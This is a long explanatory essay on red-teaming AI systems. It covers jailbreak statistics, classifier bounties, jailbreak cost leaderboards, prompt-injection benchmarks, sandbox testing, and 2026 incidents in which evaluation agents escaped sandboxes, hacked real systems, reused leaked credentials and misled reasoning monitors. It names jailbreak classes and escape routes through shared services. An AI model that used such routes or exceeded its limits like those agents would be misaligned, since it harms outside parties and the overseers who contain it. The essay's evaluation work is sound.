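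Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with word choice set to be highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries each on the same model, the best method reached 88% and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a new jailbreak tested over many tries should at least beat repeating the plain request.

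The 160 requests had a validity problem too. Ten of them were written to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, and the earlier study reported success rates above 80% in that category. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline, so a model that answers most of them isn't necessarily unsafe.

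The judge can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In one of the paper's examples, both systems fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the failure rates it reports are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge misses 24% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, compared with 10% and 30% for the second. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately for each system they compare.

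These objections undermine many comparisons between papers. They matter much less within a study that tests every system with the same requests, number of attempts and judge, provided the judge's errors are similar across systems. They also don't apply to red-teaming that only aims to find examples of failure, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge.

### How the rate grows with more tries

Over k independent tries, each with success probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 1% chance per try becomes 14% over 15 tries and 63% over 100. Even if the office assistant leaks at exactly its permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks, an attacker who plants text in 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of getting at least one file.

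The formula assumes that every target is equally weak. The three imaginary systems in the table all have an average success rate of 1% per try, but they differ in how their weaknesses are distributed across test scenarios.

| Where the weakness lies | 1 try | 15 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each try works 1% of the time in every scenario | 1% | 14% | 63% |
| Each try works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten, and never in the others | 1% | 8% | 10% |
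| Each try always works in one scenario out of a hundred, and never in the others | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Testers can't calculate the later columns from the first one, so they have to make the repeated attempts and plot the results as an attempt curve.

Anthropic published success rates for prompt injection in a February 2026 system card. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every scenario had been equally weak and the attempts independent, the rate would have passed 99% within 24 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 broken scenarios out of 14, so the safeguards' measured benefit may come from three scenarios.

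Differences in how often each request succeeds also explain a result from Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. As the temperature rose, the one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate kept rising. At higher temperatures, some requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success, and some that had often worked became less likely to succeed. The average one-try rate barely changed, but the small chances added up over 49 tries.

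Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later tries may do better than their earlier ones. Cisco, which sells security products, tried to measure the effect of persistence by testing 15 commercial models with 30,090 single messages and with 1,456 longer conversations. These are some of the results in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*:

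| Model | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro's result is odd because a good attacker in a conversation can open with any message that works alone, and so should do at least as well on the same requests as one limited to a single message. The two tests probably used different requests or kinds of attack, and if so, the gap between the columns doesn't measure persistence alone. Comparing models within a column is safer, although Cisco had only about 97 conversations per model, which gives a rate near 30% a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

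The same study found that turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that no public benchmark or model card the researchers reviewed showed this kind of difference. Reports of success rates should include the model's settings as well as the number of attempts.

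### Hours spent attacking Anthropic's filters

A count of attempts gives a careless message the same weight as a week of preparation, so some developers report the time testers spent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme for an early version of Anthropic's input and output filters. Anthropic trained these filters on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

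Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered them up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed. About 183 people counted as active participants, which required sending at least 15 messages and triggering the filters at least three times.

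To estimate the hours, the researchers divided the usage logs into fixed time slots and counted every slot in which a tester used the system. They then calibrated the totals against the hours that testers reported in a paid survey. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that it may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required the full detail of an unprotected model, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. Many of the strongest submissions exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to match items on the rubric. One report seemed to contain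 a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that kept sending text for a short time after the filter raised an alarm.

The 4,720 hours average about 26 per active tester, so the total makes the test sound more demanding than it was for any one person. Treating the 183 testers as independent campaigns gives a 95% upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that another tester like them would succeed. This bound is much less informative about a specialist who works on the problem for months.

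The filters in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made them unusable in a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a stored set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the bounty hunters never attacked this version, so the hours they spent are evidence only about the earlier filters.

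### The 2026 successor

Anthropic later retested the two-filter design at a usable refusal rate, and testers broke it. In Cunningham and colleagues' programme, they found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. Two classes of attack succeeded: scattering a request through harmless material, and disguising the reply so that it looked harmless to a filter without access to the question.

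The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each reply together with the message that prompted it. Running it on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so they next added a first classifier that uses less compute to pick out suspicious exchanges. The final version replaces that first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. This adds almost no compute because the model has already calculated the numbers the formula uses. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier.

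The table compares the four systems. High-risk again means that more than five of the eight questions were answered, and the compute column shows how much compute the filters use relative to the two-filter design.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Messages from testers | Found per 100,000 messages | Compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
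| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most solid result. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction, but they measure from the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The final version uses about 1/29 as much compute as the older two-filter design.

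False refusals fell by less than the researchers' comparison of 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38% suggests, because the 0.38% counts conversations and the 0.05% counts individual queries. When the researchers measured the older design themselves, they got 0.073%. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two systems just before it.

The final version's lead in robustness is based on a single high-risk attack found in 198,000 messages. At the two-filter design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average in that many messages, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final version may well be the strongest of the four, but these counts can't establish that. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty structure over the course of testing.

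The same test can produce two quite different figures in hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the person who found the high-risk attack needed 30. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who failed, so an attacker of average skill should expect something closer to the full 1,736 hours per discovery, although that estimate is very rough because it rests on one discovery. The testers also sent about 114 messages an hour, or one every 32 seconds, so many of them were probably using programs to help, and an hour of that work isn't equivalent to an hour of typing by hand.

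### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures resistance in dollars. Timm and colleagues divided their 67 techniques into 23 core strategies that carry the forbidden request, 21 additions such as a false appeal to authority, 17 ways of transforming the text or turning it into an image, and 6 follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

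The researchers ran all 1,500 attacks on each model in three rounds. The first round used eight requests per domain, and an attack advanced if it worked on at least half of them. The second used 24 requests with the same threshold. The remaining attacks were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, where they had to meet the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Headline cost of finding one |
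|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The raw counts understate what expertise added because the expert pool was half the size of the random one. The share of attacks that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% against Grok and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini. The headline costs come from the random search, so an experienced attacker would probably pay far less for queries, though the costs don't include the expert's wages.

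The $58 figure is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly describes it as the price of an attack that works "across every domain we tested", although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

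Dividing spending by the number of attacks found counts ten versions of one trick as ten discoveries. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes researchers who trained agents on successful injections from two attack tools, one of which produced 7,132 and the other 4,282. New attacks hijacked the agent trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other agent. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

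Timm and colleagues therefore developed a second measure that models a single attacker looking for a single jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Candidates that pass get a full test of 103 requests, which gives an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak whose true success rate is 85%. A correction raises the estimated cost when the successful candidates share most of their techniques, because the attacker is then searching for one weakness rather than several.

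By this measure, a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok costs $206. The launch post gives $24, apparently from the simpler calculation. An attacker who skips the eight-request screen would pay $954. The choice of method can change the estimated cost of the same jailbreak almost fortyfold, but it doesn't change the order of the models, which stayed the same in all of the researchers' checks on their assumptions.

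### A lower bound from finding nothing

There were no discoveries for Claude or GPT, so FAR.AI could not calculate the average effort per discovery. It instead used the rule of three, under which, if none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are universal with 95% confidence. An attacker would then have to test at least 333 candidates on average to find one. At 103 queries per candidate, that is about 34,000 queries, so the published bound of $14,200 comes to roughly 41 cents per query.

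That calculation assumes the attacker pays for the full test on every candidate. Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 for an attacker who screens candidates first, although screening should make the search much cheaper. Attacks on earlier Claude and GPT models rarely succeeded in pilot runs, so the attacker could probably drop most candidates after eight queries. If so, the researchers' formula gives a bound closer to $1,100. Claude and GPT would still rank above Grok, but the minimum gap the test can establish would shrink from roughly a hundredfold to between fivefold and elevenfold, depending on the domain.

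The bound also applies to the average cost, not the minimum. The researchers write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, but a lucky attacker can spend less. If 3 candidates in 1,000 work, someone who tries 100 has a 26% chance of finding at least one.

FAR.AI followed Chouldechova and colleagues' advice and measured the judge's errors separately for each model. The judge missed about a quarter of the real jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. For Claude and GPT, the human reviewers' sample contained no real jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate is unknown. I would still be surprised if missed jailbreaks accounted for the whole difference between 63 discoveries and none.

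FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out. These results date from July 2026, and by December other testers were working with Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, so the prices may not apply to the current versions.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The most recent public comparison of resistance to prompt injection comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks launched on 1 December 2026 by Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers. The injection benchmark measures how often an attacker compromises an agent within 15 attacks. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, gives rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

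If all attacks on a given model were independent and equally likely to work, these figures would correspond to success rates per attack of about 0.16% for Argon, 6.7% for Kimi and 17% for Nemotron. A 15-attack rate puts weak models close together near 100% and makes differences between strong ones easier to see, which helps a buyer choosing among the best. A one-attack rate separates the weak models better.

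Gray Swan builds its benchmarks partly from public contests. In one contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so an agent that leaked a file and mentioned it in its reply would have passed. The company behind the office assistant would call that a leak, which means it can't use rates scored this way as estimates for its own claim.

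Before the tracker appeared, Anthropic had used a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark with 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time within 15. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so strong resistance to a malicious user evidently doesn't guarantee strong resistance to a malicious document.

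An outside tracker helps because developers' own figures are rarely comparable. VentureBeat contrasts two published figures. One is a score against known attacks on a single kind of interface, and the other is the rate at which an adaptive attacker's individual attempts succeeded across 129 browser environments. In its launch materials for Gemini 3, Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no figure.

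Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and protection for AI systems, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers, and it benefits from showing that models need protection. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, but its model came last on injection, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't bias that result in NVIDIA's favor. Gray Swan releases its results for others to examine, which is a better safeguard than the policy alone.

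### What a price leaves out

A dollar figure describes one way of searching at one moment. FAR.AI's figure leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues expect to work better against the strongest models. Somebody may also invent a technique unlike any of the 67. The price would then drop suddenly without any change to the model, and nobody could have predicted the drop from the earlier figure.

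Most attackers don't have to pay to discover a jailbreak. Once someone posts one that works, others pay only for the queries that use it, until the developer blocks it. NIST reports that in contest data the US government's AI testing centre analysed with Gray Swan, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. An attacker who has paid to break a strong model may therefore be able to break several weaker ones without paying to find new attacks. For someone who only wants an answer, from any model, the relevant figure is the lowest cost on the leaderboard rather than the average.

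Some omissions make attacks look too cheap. FAR.AI's attacker already has the software, so the price excludes the cost of writing it. The price also excludes the risk of getting caught. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated blocked requests could make a search of 34,000 queries far harder than you would expect from its price.

The formula also multiplies everything by the developer's price per query. If a developer halves its prices, its model becomes half as expensive to break, even though its safeguards haven't changed. A model that writes long, costly replies looks more secure for the same reason. Publishing the number of queries alongside the dollar figure would separate the strength of the controls from the developer's prices. At 41 cents a query, the $2,000 in the office assistant's claim pays for about 4,900 tries, and a price cut could double that number without any change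 to the claim.

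## Testing the permissions, sandboxes and network limits of AI agents

The prices and hours in the last section measure controls that a model or filter has learned, but some of the office assistant's controls are ordinary code, such as the permission check on outgoing files. Suppose the company also runs the assistant in a sandbox, with a network rule that stops it from contacting outside machines. A control like this has no success rate in the usual sense. If the rule blocks a connection to an outside server once, it should block the same connection every time, unless somebody changes the settings.

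To test a coded control, such as a sandbox, testers list the actions it should block and attempt each one. They expect every attempt to be denied, so a single success shows that the control doesn't block everything it should. Tests of a learned control instead estimate how often it fails. A denial from a coded control is stronger evidence than a single refusal from a model, but it applies only to that action under that configuration, so testers run the list again after every configuration change.

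### Attempting each forbidden action

These tests leave out the language model. A script logs in with the assistant's own account, on the machine where the assistant runs, and tries everything the assistant must not do. This simulates a model completely controlled by a planted document, so only the code can block forbidden actions. Property-based fuzzing, described earlier, checks the permission check's logic for mistakes, while these tests examine the installed system, where a correct program may be running with the wrong settings.

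After each attempt at a forbidden action, the testers confirm that the action didn't happen, that the control returned a denial, and that the log names the account and the action. Without the log entry, an attacker's repeated attempts could go unnoticed. For each forbidden action, the testers also need to confirm that a comparable permitted action succeeds, as a positive control. Otherwise, an unplugged network cable would make the network rule appear to work.

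| Forbidden action | Expected result | Partner that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Email an unapproved file to a supplier | The permission check holds the email | Email an approved file to the same supplier |
| Open a file in the payroll folder | The shared drive refuses | Open a file in the user's own folder |
| Connect to an outside web server | The network rule blocks the connection | Connect to the company's mail server |
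| Change the permission check's settings | The server refuses | Ask the check about a pending email |
| Delete a log entry | The log server refuses | Add a log entry |

The last two rows test whether the assistant can tamper with the controls themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added restrictions to stop research workloads from changing their own network limits. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI warns that passing such tests once isn't enough. Gaps often result from human error or several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

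For example, an administrator might let the office assistant use an internal service that converts documents to PDF. Another team later lets the converter fetch images from the web, so the assistant can now reach the web through the converter. The unchanged network rule still blocks direct connections, so the test in the table still passes. The testers would notice the problem only if they also tried to make every service the assistant can reach contact a test server outside the company, then checked whether that server received a request.

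A list like this contains only the routes people have thought of. To address this, OpenAI has AI agents continuously attack its own systems, looking for ways to break the rules that are supposed to hold. An agent may find a route such as the converter before anyone has listed it.

### Making one component fail

Attempting forbidden actions shows whether the controls work when every component is running normally. To learn what happens when a component fails, testers break each one on purpose and repeat the forbidden actions. The results here are invented.

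| Component made to fail | What should still happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model, replaced by a script that obeys every planted instruction | Unapproved files stay inside the company | Pass |
| The permission check, which stops answering | The mail server holds all outgoing files | Fail: the server waits 30 seconds, then sends them |
| The network rule, switched off | A separate firewall blocks outside connections | Pass |
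| The log server, with a full disk | The assistant stops sending files | Fail: it carries on and leaves no record |

In the second row, the mail server fails open: it lets the action through when it gets no answer from the permission check. Somebody may have chosen that setting so that a brief fault wouldn't delay everyone's email. The engineers can make the server fail closed, so that it blocks the action instead, but then every fault in the check also blocks legitimate files. If the check is down 2% of the time and staff send files around the clock, these faults alone would exceed the company's limit of 1 wrongly blocked task in 100. The engineers therefore have to make the check more reliable as well as stricter.

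Developers use the same technique on learned controls. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, in which UK AISI could get certain safeguards switched off to examine the others. UK AISI's testers also attacked the whole product and found configuration faults that let people put malicious content in or get it out without triggering the moderation system. A test of the moderation system alone would have missed these faults, because the content never reached it.

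### Why components that pass alone can fail together

Each component's designers make assumptions about the other components. The office assistant's permission check is effective only if users know what they are approving, and the approval page is effective only if the assistant describes the file honestly. If the assistant describes a confidential draft as the lunch menu, as in the earlier example, the draft gets past both controls.

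Coded controls can also share a weakness, just as a filter and refusal training can. If two network controls are each misconfigured 1% of the time, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year if the faults are unrelated, but for about 88 hours if one bad setting on a shared server disables them together. Test results look the same for both arrangements until someone breaks the shared server. OpenAI's research environment had this kind of weakness because many separate workloads used the same credential for the service that supplied their software packages.

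The clearest published case of a combined failure comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and uses a computer for the user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. It found two ordinary software flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into.

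At first, CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product would block an attack. Further analysis showed that an attacker could bypass those protections by also hijacking the agent with injected instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of the report.

A security team that graded the two flaws separately could easily have given both a low priority. Specialists in prompt injection might never have looked for them, since finding them took knowledge of conventional software security. CAISI's team had expertise in both fields and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

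OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 50% figure or the step that failed in the other half. Software flaws usually behave the same way each time, so the hijacking was probably the less reliable part. Even at 50%, an attacker who tries the chain on five users has a 97% chance of succeeding against at least one, if the attempts are independent.

When a chain includes a learned component, testers have to repeat it many times, even if every other link is ordinary code. They should also record which protection makes a flaw harmless, instead of just marking it "not exploitable". If the office assistant's engineers find a bug that matters only when the permission check fails, they can add it to the tests that switch the check off. Five components make only ten pairs, so the engineers can also test breaking two at a time.

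### Test environments that leaked in 2026

Cybersecurity evaluations test a sandbox unusually hard, because a capable model is told to break into computers, often with its usual filters switched off. In 2026, models in several such evaluations acted against real systems.

| Evaluation | Internet access | Outcome | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal | Supposed to be closed; agents exploited a software flaw | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |
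| Anthropic's models, in tests built by the security company Irregular | Supposed to be closed; left open by mistake | Four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems, the earliest in January | Anthropic found three in July and one in August |
| OpenAI's models, in tests run by Irregular | Supposed to be closed; left open by mistake | A model broke into a real website | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
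| UK AISI | Deliberately open | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 25–28 July | UK AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July |

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through the internal package service. The controls would have passed a test that day that tried only direct connections.

According to OpenAI, agents had already used the package service to reach the internet by 26 May. On 27 June an alert led responders to one of the evaluations, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, blocked the vulnerable routes and withdrew the shared credential from new workloads. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the internet again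 through a different flaw in the same service.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders can't easily check its account of May and June. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis but limited it to the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

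Repeating the June attack after the repair would have shown that the repair worked, but it wouldn't have revealed the second flaw, and the agents would still have escaped. A checklist probably wouldn't have found that flaw either, because nobody knew about it. But a separate control that stopped the package service from making outside connections would have worked against both flaws. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster of machines.

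Anthropic's incidents did not depend on such a flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. In one evaluation, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its disclosure hadn't noticed anything. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models also attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, and Irregular reported related incidents involving other laboratories in the same environment.

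Anthropic first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. It later withdrew that strong claim about Claude's beliefs. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their task. It also said the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both explanations can be true, but the isolation failure is much easier to address. Trying once to connect to the internet from each machine before the evaluation began could have exposed the mistake.

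Searching old records is a poor substitute for that check. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. By the arithmetic used earlier for clean runs, finding four out of four is compatible with a search that catches only 47% of such cases. The true figure could be even lower, because Anthropic already knew what those four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

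UK AISI's case was different because no isolation control failed. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The most serious attempt was to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation hasn't found any resulting harm. Earlier in July, AISI had published an exercise in which AI models looked for misconfigurations in its own research platform, but such a search can't be expected to flag a connection the team opened on purpose.

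Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a weak basis for comparing the models because the runs affected one another. One agent left instructions and accounts in public places, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed.

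All of these evaluations ran without some of the safeguards that come with released products, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents were over a hundred times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of a released product. OpenAI attributes this reduction to ChatGPT's set-up in one part of its report and to the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

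### Building a safer test environment

The company testing the office assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its testers plan to switch off the permission check and plant documents that tell the assistant to send files out. If they do this on the real network, a successful attack will leak a real file.

Testers build a copy of the agent's environment with invented files, a fake mail server and no route to the outside. Before they start, they verify the isolation by trying the forbidden connections from every machine in the copy, including through shared services, and they repeat this whenever someone changes the set-up. Fictional suppliers get web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so no real company can own one.

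Cutting off the internet makes some tests less realistic, and agents often need to download software. Testers can provide a local store of approved packages instead, but the store can itself become a way out. This happened with OpenAI's package service, which was meant to be such a store, partly because it could fetch things from outside. Testers can reduce this risk by filling the store beforehand and then disconnecting it. UK AISI now expects its evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

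Testers should also check that the agent can complete its task by permitted means. Some prompts in UK AISI's runs misled the agent into thinking it had to go beyond the rules to succeed, and OpenAI lists impossible tasks among the causes of its own incident. Prompts should state which systems are in scope, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did. But clear instructions can't replace a network control. UK AISI writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Its agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the information needed to solve the task properly.

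Each run gets its own credentials, which give access only to what that run needs and expire when it ends. The testers then rebuild the environment from a clean copy, because anything left behind can help the next agent. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Leftovers that look harmless can also reveal information about the testers. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

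The testers can catch a leak quickly by setting an alarm to go off if the unique strings already planted in the test files appear in traffic leaving the copy. They can also plant a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it shows that the assistant is exploring where it shouldn't. OpenAI is adding such decoys and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work.

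Someone has to be monitoring alerts as they come in. UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the evaluation. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, long enough for a live monitor to have intervened.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it reads. OpenAI says that its current system, which examines models' written reasoning along with their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, after studying the case closely. When Anthropic tested a similar kind of monitor on its own incidents, it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.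 Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably. Another advantage of a network alarm is that it doesn't depend on interpreting the model's reasoning.

Testers also need to agree beforehand on when to stop a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced the alert to the right evaluation but had to decide on the spot whether it was serious enough to stop the evaluation. Under the new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

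Stopping the agent's program may not be enough. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The office assistant's testers should therefore cut the network, cancel the run's credentials and confirm that they no longer work. They can rehearse this before the first real test by sending one of their own markers towards the outside and timing how long someone takes to shut everything down.

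## How independent red-teaming is organised

So far, the company behind the office assistant has run all its own tests. It wrote the claim, chose the judge and decided when to stop, and it wants to tell its customers the assistant is safe. Outside testers have less reason to run weak tests, and they may try attacks the engineers wouldn't think of. But they depend on the company for access to the system, and often for permission to publish their findings.

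### Forms of outside testing

Developers often hire outside specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that the company commissions. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to a model, often before release. In methodology reviews, they check OpenAI's tests instead of running new ones. For example, OpenAI retrained its open model gpt-oss to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method and changed the final procedure in response. In the third kind, subject experts try the model on tasks from their field and rate how much it helps. OpenAI doesn't count this as red-teaming, because the experts aren't trying to defeat a particular safeguard.

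Government institutes do similar work with public money, so they don't need fees from developers such as OpenAI. They still need OpenAI's cooperation, since the company describes its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary. The institutes can also bring knowledge that developers lack. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent, described in the last section, shows how testers with a different background can help.

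A bounty programme pays people who find a failure that meets the developer's criteria, as Anthropic's programmes for its filters did. Open competitions, such as Gray Swan's, offer prizes for attacks, often on several companies' models at once.

Public exercises invite people with no special training. At DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked language models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions, and most had less than an hour in total. The organisers collected over 17,000 conversations. An exercise like this can reveal easy failures and problems that specialists wouldn't notice, but it is weak evidence about what an attacker could do by working on one idea for a week.

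Researchers test released products without asking the developer for permission. At the other extreme, embedded evaluators work inside the company and use some of the same code, records and tools as its staff.

The table describes typical arrangements, though the terms vary from one contract or contest to another.

| Form | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Who checks the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
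| Contracted specialists | The developer, in fees or free use of models, though some testers decline payment | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards removed | The testers, usually after the developer's review | The developer, unless it pays for a retest |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Unreleased models and some internal information, by voluntary agreement | The institute and the developer, within the agreement | The institute, if it keeps its access |
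| Bounties | The developer, for findings it accepts | A product or a test version of it | Often nobody without the developer's consent | The developer |
| Open competitions | Organisers and sponsors | Models behind a contest website | Mainly the organisers | Nobody, unless the organisers repeat the contest |
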